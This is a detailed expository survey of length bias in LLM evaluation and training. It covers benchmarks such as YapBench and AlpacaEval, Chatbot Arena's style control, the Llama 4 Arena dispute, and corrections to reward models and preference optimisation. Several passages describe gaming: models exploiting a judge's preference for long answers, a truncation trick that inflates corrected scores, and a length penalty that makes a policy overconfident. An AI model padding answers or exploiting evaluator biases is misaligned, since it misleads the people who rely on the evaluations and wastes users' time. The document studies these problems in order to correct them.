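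For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they considered correct, clear and sufficient. The reply to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", and the reply to an unclear message is usually a short request for clarification. A model's YapScore on a prompt is

max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of its reply and B is the length of the minimal one, both in characters. The count leaves out formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. If the minimal reply is "0" and the model writes 147 characters about the freezing point of water, its score is 146. The YapIndex is the average of a model's median scores in the three categories.

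All 76 models and model settings had a median above zero in every category. The table shows the medians for eight of them.

| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
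| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Small scores mean little, because a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." already has 29 more characters than the minimal reply, "Canberra". At about six characters a word, GLM-4.5's index is equivalent to nearly 240 unnecessary words, which is much harder to defend.

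The models also differed in when they wrote too much. GPT-5 was the briefest on factual questions but used about 45 extra words in its reply to a typical unclear message. When someone sent DeepSeek V3.2 only the digit "1", the model explained that 1 is the first natural number and is neither prime nor composite.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF too, so RLHF doesn't have to make a model wordy on simple requests. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation between release date and index was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be due to chance. Developers can also change this behaviour quickly, as GLM-4.7 had an index of 66.3.

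YapBench doesn't test whether answers are correct, so a brief wrong answer would score as well as a brief right one. The researchers also decided that the short replies were sufficient without asking users to judge these prompts, though they cite research in which users preferred short answers for simple tasks. Someone who asks for the largest planet might enjoy learning that all the others would fit inside Jupiter, but someone who types "1" is less likely to want a paragraph about prime numbers.

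### Separating length from content

Two comparisons can help show whether a judge is rewarding content or length. For example, the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?" might get this 16-word answer: "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in small portions, and reheat it until steaming."

The first comparison holds the content fixed and varies the length. Adding the sentence "Many people freeze cooked rice, and it's a handy way to save time on weekdays" makes the answer almost twice as long but no more useful, so a judge who chooses the longer version is rewarding padding.

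The next comparison holds the length fixed and varies the content. The alternative to the original is "Yes. Many people freeze cooked rice, and it's a handy way to save time on weekdays." It also has 16 words but leaves out all the instructions. A judge who considers content should choose the original, while one who goes only by length has no reason to choose either.

One question is weak evidence, so both comparisons need many questions, including some that need a page-long answer, and the judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge fails the first comparison but passes the second, that judge's narrow preferences for longer answers should count for less.

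Neither comparison shows how much detail is worth reading. A third answer that also explained how to thaw the rice and which containers to use would have more content and more words. A cook with a full freezer might want all of it, but someone who only wanted to know whether freezing was safe might not, so the person who asked is the best judge of whether the longer answer is better.

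## Can a leaderboard be corrected for length?

Leaderboard operators can't ask every user whether the longer answer was worth reading, but they can correct the scores afterwards by estimating what each system would have scored at equal length. The best-known corrections are from AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, and Chatbot Arena, where the public votes. Both made it harder to climb the rankings by writing more, but their assumptions don't hold for every system.

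### AlpacaEval's regression

AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first, because they had found that people had a similar bias to the judge's towards longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that model developers could exploit the judge's bias far more than they could people's.

Dubois and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts

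P(m preferred to b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second part, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts on m follow length. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, further increases in length matter less and less. The third part adjusts for the instruction, with γ_x measuring its difficulty for the baseline and the ψ terms measuring how much that difficulty affects each model.

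The developers estimate γ_x once, from all the models together, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing models' scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the 805 instructions:

100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

Stiennon and colleagues had done much the same for Reddit summaries, using the logarithm of the length ratio instead of tanh(d).

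In an invented example without the instruction term, the log-odds of a win are 0.2 + 0.8 × tanh(d). If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, d is 1 and tanh(d) is about 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.81, and the model wins 69% of comparisons. At d = 0 the log-odds are 0.2, so the length-controlled win rate is 55%. Doubling the extra length to d = 2 would raise the uncorrected win rate only to 73%.

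The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 55% into 45%. Dividing a win rate by length would lose both properties.

### What the correction changed

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. A good score should not change much with the instruction, since the model is the same. The table shows the win rates of three models before and after the correction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so it scores exactly 50% when it gets no extra instruction.

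| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, corrected | Usual, raw | Usual, corrected | Detailed, raw | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, but Claude 2.1's only from 15 to 12. Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 gained five points when asked for detail, matching the June 2023 GPT-4. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

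Correcting for length also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour longer answers, so it isn't a neutral standard for length. If the LLM judge had been no more biased than the voters, removing its bias would probably have lowered the agreement. The rise therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, but not that length should get no credit.

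The changes in rank were large. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were 56% as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, though their developers may not have intended this.

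A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves only the best ones whole. The short answers lose and the whole ones win, so a regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, and a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They now penalise large values of the length coefficient φ, so the fit attributes poor results to the model before length. This reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

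"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also tests two simpler corrections. One averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for those where it was shorter. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only to 0.95, and the truncation trick gained almost 41 points because very few answers were left in one of the groups. The other correction divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It reached a correlation of 0.96 and cut the gain from the trick to 3.6 points, but its results can no longer be read as win rates.

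### Answers that never overlap in length

A regression can estimate how a model would do at equal length only if it is fitted to answers of different lengths from that model. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether the requirement is met.

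Suppose a model's answers are always two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Then tanh(d) is always between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is almost constant. If the model wins 73% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are about 1. The regression can fit these verdicts equally well with a strength difference of 1 and no length effect, which gives a corrected win rate of 73%, or with no strength difference and a length coefficient φ of about 1, which gives 50%.

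The penalty on large values of φ, meant to guard against truncation, would push the fit towards the first explanation, so it may overrate a model that is always wordy. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect on models that weren't designed to game the leaderboard, but it would matter most for a model whose lengths barely vary relative to the baseline's.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues may have run into this problem. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, its own answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled win rate seemed too high given that its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, rose only from 41.45 to 43.90. The mismatch is suspicious but not proof, because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking such models for shorter or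 longer answers, which would supply the missing comparisons.

### What equal length leaves out

Even with plenty of overlap, the regression may have the wrong shape. Lee and colleagues at Google (2023) made a similar adjustment in *RLAIF*, which compared human and AI feedback for training. They fitted a logistic regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths and took its prediction at a ratio of 1. They called the method imperfect because it assumes the regression has correctly learned how length affects preferences.

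That assumption can fail in AlpacaEval too. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's win rate rose as its answers lengthened to an average of about 700 words, then fell at about 900. For a given model, the length term φ × tanh(d) can only rise with length or only fall, so it can't represent a judge who prefers more detail up to a point.

Setting the length term to zero also removes credit for useful content that makes answers longer, such as an important exception in a legal answer. It can also give credit for text the model never wrote. The June 2023 GPT-4 gained 14 points because the regression predicted better results for longer answers, but its users would still have received the short ones. Dubois and colleagues list the wish to compare models at equal length as a simplifying assumption. That comparison suits a developer choosing a model to build on, since answer length is fairly easy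 to change. Someone choosing an assistant to use as it is may care more about the uncorrected result, if the judge's length preference matches their own.

### Changing the reference instead

AdapAlpaca, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, controls for length before the judge sees the answers. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length ranges. The evaluator compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same range, so a 150-word answer is judged against a short reference.

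The main difference from regression is that every verdict compares two real answers of similar length, so nobody has to predict how a model would have done at a length it never used. A model that is always wordy causes no special problem as long as the references are long enough to match. Padding also becomes a poor strategy, because a padded answer is compared with a reference that uses the same space to give more information.

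A weakness of matching is that models face different opponents. Suppose one model always writes about 150 words and another about 700, and each wins half of its comparisons. They get the same score, even though GPT-4's short references won only 20.7% of comparisons against its ordinary answers and its long ones won 71.2%. If those win rates combine as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would prefer the second model's answers to the first's about 90% of the time. AdapAlpaca measures how well a model uses the length it chose, much as the budget rule for book summaries did, but gives little evidence of whether that length was a good choice. The ranges are also wide enough that some pairs still differ noticeably in length.

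### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, an LMSYS research project that became the company Arena (formerly LMArena), ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. In August 2024 its organisers introduced "style control" after people asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

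Style control adds four features to the regression: answer length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the organisers divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The organisers then normalise these values so that the effects of different features are comparable.

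Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would beat it about 56% of the time. When the organisers left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

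The table shows how five models moved in the overall ranking. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it had risen substantially. Claude 3 Opus moved much more when LMSYS controlled for formatting than when it controlled for length, so correcting for length alone would have left most of the model's disadvantage uncorrected.

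Unlike AlpacaEval, style control uses one length coefficient for all models. A model that always writes long answers is less of a problem, because the method can estimate from votes on other models how much voters reward length. But it also assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which is doubtful, since a strong model may add useful detail while a weak one repeats itself. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, ratings of news summaries showed such a difference between the feedback model and the human references.

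LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer may be both longer and more accurate, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). Testers soon noticed that this was not the version people could download.

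The organisers responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison also quotes: "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." They said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its comparisons, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and said they were updating their policies.

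The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in those comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't attribute the whole gap to length and formatting.

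heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta had also labelled the model as experimental. By September 2025, LMArena's (2025) leaderboard policy allowed only generally available models.

Style control could have removed at most part of the experimental version's advantage, because it only adjusts for the features in the regression, and a cheerful tone was not one of them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also counts emojis and classifies the sentiment of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. But a developer who trains a model directly on human preferences may find other features that voters like, including some nobody has thought to measure.

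### How the Arena ranks models now

Style control became the default during 2025. In a copy of the leaderboard from early that year on Hugging Face, the style-controlled rank is still a second column beside the ordinary one. The switch had happened by 26 August, when Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there. The changelog starts in July and doesn't record the switch, so the switch probably happened before then.

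In late 2026 Arena still ranks models by Bradley–Terry with extra features for style, according to its *FAQ*. Style control was the default view of the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers can see how much the correction affects a given model.

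The organisers have corrected for other biases in the same way. Since May 2026 they have counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation, so the organisers added a feature for each bias to the regression. They also give less weight to very common pairings so that popular models don't dominate the result.

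Each model now has a single rank based on its score and a "rank spread" from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap. The confidence intervals show the uncertainty from a limited number of votes and would not reveal a badly chosen style feature.

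LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025. So voters apparently did not learn to discount length during those months, even though developers had a strong incentive to make responses longer.

### Correcting for more than length

Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections, including Arena-Hard, which Yin and colleagues used to test their models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another such leaderboard, based on the chats of registered users, who occasionally compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because users could also declare a tie.

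Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The table shows some of the rankings from September 2025, with ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

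The two Gemini models often wrote longer answers and lost the most from the length correction. Correcting for formatting is easier to defend in some cases, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI used them through OpenAI's API. With only formatting controlled, o3 rose from ninth to fifth.

Loading time is the most doubtful of the three. Users preferred answers that took longer to arrive, and Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought. But a model that reasons before answering takes longer because it does more work, and Claude's thinking versions beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. If the extra time improved its answers, some of that drop was a penalty for the improvement.

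## Can training be corrected for length?

Developers have to correct the training itself to make models less wordy, because correcting a leaderboard changes only the ranking. They can correct the preference data, the reward model or the optimisation step. Each approach has shortened answers in experiments, sometimes while improving them. None has worked on every dataset, and in a 2026 experiment a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate.

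### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data so that longer responses are preferred as often as shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues grouped the labelled pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and dropped pairs until this was true in each group. If the preferred response was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300.

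The table shows how this affected the reward model and the policy trained with it. The win rate is against ordinary RLHF, as judged by simulated annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
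| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Answer length after ordinary RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Answer length after balanced RLHF (tokens) | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Win rate of balanced over ordinary RLHF | no result | 57% | 44% |

On Stack Exchange, balancing worked very well. The answers were even shorter than the SFT model's, which averaged 203 tokens, and the LLM judges preferred them, although such judges often favour longer answers. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model little better than chance, so before balancing it had probably learned mostly to favour length.

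Lower accuracy on labels that favour length isn't always a bad sign. The Stack Exchange reward model lost eight points of accuracy but trained a better policy.

On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed. Content may partly explain this, because a reward model that rewards detail will tend to score longer responses higher even when length no longer predicts the label.

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding pairs instead of dropping them. They took a response that had lost its comparison and labelled it as better than a response to a different prompt. An answer to the wrong question is worse whatever its length, so these pairs train the reward model to take the prompt into account. Accuracy rose slightly on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and the correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets. The effect on the policies was less consistent.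 WebGPT answers shrank to 139 tokens with almost no loss in win rate, but RLCD answers grew to 112 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) describes a way to create pairs that separate length from content. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in 50,000 pairs where the preferred response was longer. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, for instance by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but changed the meaning, such as by removing details.

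A reference reward model then compared the responses in each pair repeatedly, each time with one response rewritten to a different length. In 47% of pairs, it reversed its original choice in more than half of these comparisons. If, for example, it had chosen the long response A over B but chose B once A was cut to B's length, the new training data included the shortened A, labelled as worse than B. The data also included the original A, labelled as better than an equally long version with poorer content.

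The relabelling is a weak point because the new label comes from the reference model's reversed choice, and no person checked that B was better. If people had chosen A for its content, the new label is wrong.

On AlpacaEval's instructions, the resulting policy gave answers about 45% shorter than those of a policy trained with the uncorrected reward model. It won 32.6% of comparisons against Llama-2-7B-chat, while the other policy won 28.5%. Corrected for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%, respectively.

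It is hard to see how the reward model achieved this. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better, it was right 51% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Kim and colleagues also tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which the much shorter answer had won, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is also about chance. It had clearly stopped rewarding length, but there is little sign that it had learned to judge content. Perhaps the policy, which started from a small model that wrote long answers, improved mainly because it rambled less.

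### Giving length its own score

Other researchers leave the labels unchanged and train a second reward model to account for length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together and multiplied their scores. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the second had 560 million. The smaller model also had a higher learning rate and received inputs with added random noise, so it could learn crude features such as length but not much meaning. It is meant to account for the labels that length can explain, so that the main model has to learn the rest. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the main model, whose scores varied less with response length than an ordinary reward model's.

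This method does not restrict the small model to capturing only length. It might also pick up a preference for formatting, which would be welcome, or some simple signs of real quality, which the main model would then fail to learn.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a more direct version. A single reward model has two output layers, or heads, one giving a quality score Q and the other a length score L. Training fits their sum to the preference labels by minimising

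−log σ(ΔQ + ΔL),

where ΔQ and ΔL are the preferred response's scores minus the rejected one's. Suppose ΔQ is 0 and the length head already favours the preferred response by 2. The model then gives the label a probability of 88%, so the loss pushes the quality head with a force of only 0.12. If the length head were neutral, the force would be 0.5.

To keep length in the right head, the researchers add the term

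|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length),

which is lowest when Q is unrelated to length and L follows it exactly. A further term discourages overlap between the two heads' weights. After training, they discard the length head and use only Q as the reward.

On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations ranked by volunteers, correcting for length lowered accuracy on the labels from 70.1% to 69.2%. It also lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01.

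Despite that near-zero correlation, the corrected model still favoured longer responses. It was right in 82.4% of pairs where people had preferred the longer response and in 45.4% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the model must have chosen it about 73% of the time, compared with about 78% for the uncorrected model. The correlation mixes responses to different prompts, so a reward can be unrelated to length overall and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

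The policies are better evidence for the method. The researchers trained many of them under different settings and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length. Policies trained with the quality head did better than others of the same average length when that length was about 210 tokens or more. Eight students compared answers at three matched lengths and also preferred those from the quality-head policies.

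Other teams have had mixed results with ODIN. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy's answers were half as long as the SFT model's, but its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, below the SFT model's 17.0%.

### Learning to read a length limit

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested ordinary reward models by replacing every prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. One reward model, based on Qwen2-1.5B, matched 63.9% of the labels with the right prompts, 64.1% with empty ones and 64.4% with the wrong ones. Across six models, at least 85% of choices stayed the same, so the models hardly used the prompt and couldn't account for how long the answer should be.

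Their remedy is to compare two prompts for one response. Suppose people preferred a 120-word explanation of tides. The new data says that this response suits "Explain tides" better than "Explain tides in 50 words or less". For a rejected response of 120 words, the data says that it suits "Explain tides in 200 words or less" better than the plain request. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l)),

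where x is the plain prompt, x₁ adds a limit that the preferred response y_w breaks, x₂ adds a limit that the rejected response y_l meets, and λ balances the two parts. The same response appears on both sides of each comparison, so its length alone can't favour either side. The model has to check the length against the limit.

When Cai and colleagues left out either part, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. A model trained only on examples of broken length limits gave lower scores whenever the prompt set a limit, even if the response met it.

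To test judgement of quality, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, making the better response longer in one version and shorter in the other. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the better response 55.6% of the time after ordinary training, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with the new method. When reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were used to train a smaller policy, the new method cut the policy's average answer length by more than half compared with ordinary training, and raised its win rate against its starting model from 40.3% to 49.3%.

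The results suggest that learning to obey length limits also stops a model from rewarding length when the prompt sets no limit, though it isn't obvious why. The method still lets users ask for a particular length, which is useful because different questions need answers of different lengths. It roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and Cai and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

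### Removing length from a finished reward model

Retraining may be unnecessary. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction for reward models that are already trained. It uses the model's activations, the list of numbers that the model computes for a response just before the final score. The researchers averaged the activations for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that roughly stands for verbosity. They then replaced each activation h with

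h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p, and let the model compute the score as usual.

The table shows how often the paper's five reward models chose the correct answer over a wrong one on GSM8K's school mathematics questions, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | Concise, after | Wordy correct answer, before | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
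| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction stopped DeBERTa from rewarding extra words, but the model was still no better than chance at judging the mathematics. For three of the four newer models, the correction recovered much of the accuracy they had lost on wordy answers. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

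The correction lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models, although the researchers derived a new direction from similar prompts for that test. The method therefore loses little accuracy, but it may need fresh examples for each kind of task.

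### When the bias runs the other way

According to *One Bias After Another*, Skywork and AllenAI may have created the newer models' reversed bias by curating their training data against verbose responses.

On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that increase may be deserved, since the longer responses may contain more. But the same reward model can apparently penalise a wordy mathematics solution and still score longer responses higher in general.

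A length penalty designed for a reward model like DeBERTa would make this reversed bias worse. If a model already prefers a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one, subtracting points for length widens the gap. A correction can also increase a model's correlation with length. On RewardBench 2, the direction learned from mathematics raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 and lowered its accuracy by about two points. Developers therefore need to measure whether a model favours long or short answers on each kind of prompt before correcting it.

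Measuring the correlation between reward and length on a mixture of prompts can hide a length bias, as it did with ODIN. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published correction that estimates the overall trend of reward with length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the correction cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses pooled together. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

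### Penalties during optimisation

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change what the policy is trained to maximise. Shapira and colleagues' formula, which divides a feature's covariance with the reward by the KL weight β, helps compare the two usual methods.

Raising β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, reduces the growth in length, but it reduces every other change by the same factor, including any improvement in quality.

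A length penalty subtracts α × length from the reward. The covariance between length and the penalised reward is then

Cov(length, reward) − α × Var(length),

which is zero when α equals the first term divided by the variance. In the earlier worked example, the covariance was 16 and the variance 1,600, so α should be 0.01 per token, exactly what the reward model paid for each token. The penalty would be the same if longer answers had earned their higher rewards by being more accurate. The right α also shifts during training as the policy's answers change, and for this reason the *ODIN* researchers treated it as a setting to tune.

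Singhal and colleagues tested both methods and two others: rescaling the rewards to a steady average and spread, and leaving answers over a certain length out of the updates. The table shows the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Change to training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RLHF) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
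| KL penalty three times as heavy | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

Two of these changes cut the length of WebGPT answers by almost half while reducing their win rate only a little. On the other datasets the policies lost more than they gained, and answers were always longer than the SFT model's. A stronger KL penalty didn't shorten RLCD answers at all. These failures suggest that the policy had few ways to raise its reward except by writing more.

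The experiments in *ODIN* support the same conclusion. A heavier KL penalty limited length but also kept the policy close to its starting model, and GPT-4 judged its responses worse. A length penalty gave better results at a given length, but the separate heads gave better results still.

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues worked the penalty into its loss:

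−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + α|y_w| − α|y_l|),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The plus sign before α|y_w| looks wrong for a penalty on length. But when the preferred response is longer, the new terms already explain part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from it.

For example, suppose α is 0.01 and the policy hasn't yet moved from its starting model. If the preferred response is 60 tokens longer, the new terms add 0.6, and the pair's gradient weight is 0.35 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 60 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.65, so the policy learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

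With the length term, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length, and the change in GPT-4's verdicts at the same β was not statistically significant. Policies with a small β and the length term wrote answers about as long as policies with a large β and no length term, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summaries. They had also moved further from the starting model. It therefore seems better to limit length directly than to use a large β, which limits every change at once.

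The term doesn't always shorten answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, answers became 10–13% shorter in two models that had already learned to follow instructions, but grew by 7–13% in two that started from base models. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* also changes the loss, to reduce the influence of length on a response's likelihood. This change shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

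### Where the pressure goes

Shorter answers can be worse in ways that a measurement of length won't show. The covariance formula suggests why. After a length penalty, the covariance between any other feature and the reward becomes

Cov(feature, reward) − α × Cov(feature, length).

If a feature is more common in short answers, the last covariance is negative and the penalty increases the reward for that feature. A confident tone is a likely example, since expressing uncertainty takes extra words.

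Reward models already penalize expressions of doubt. When *One Bias After Another* added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models it tested fell by an average of 22.6 points.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests directly whether a length penalty makes a model more confident. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a recent Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

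| | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
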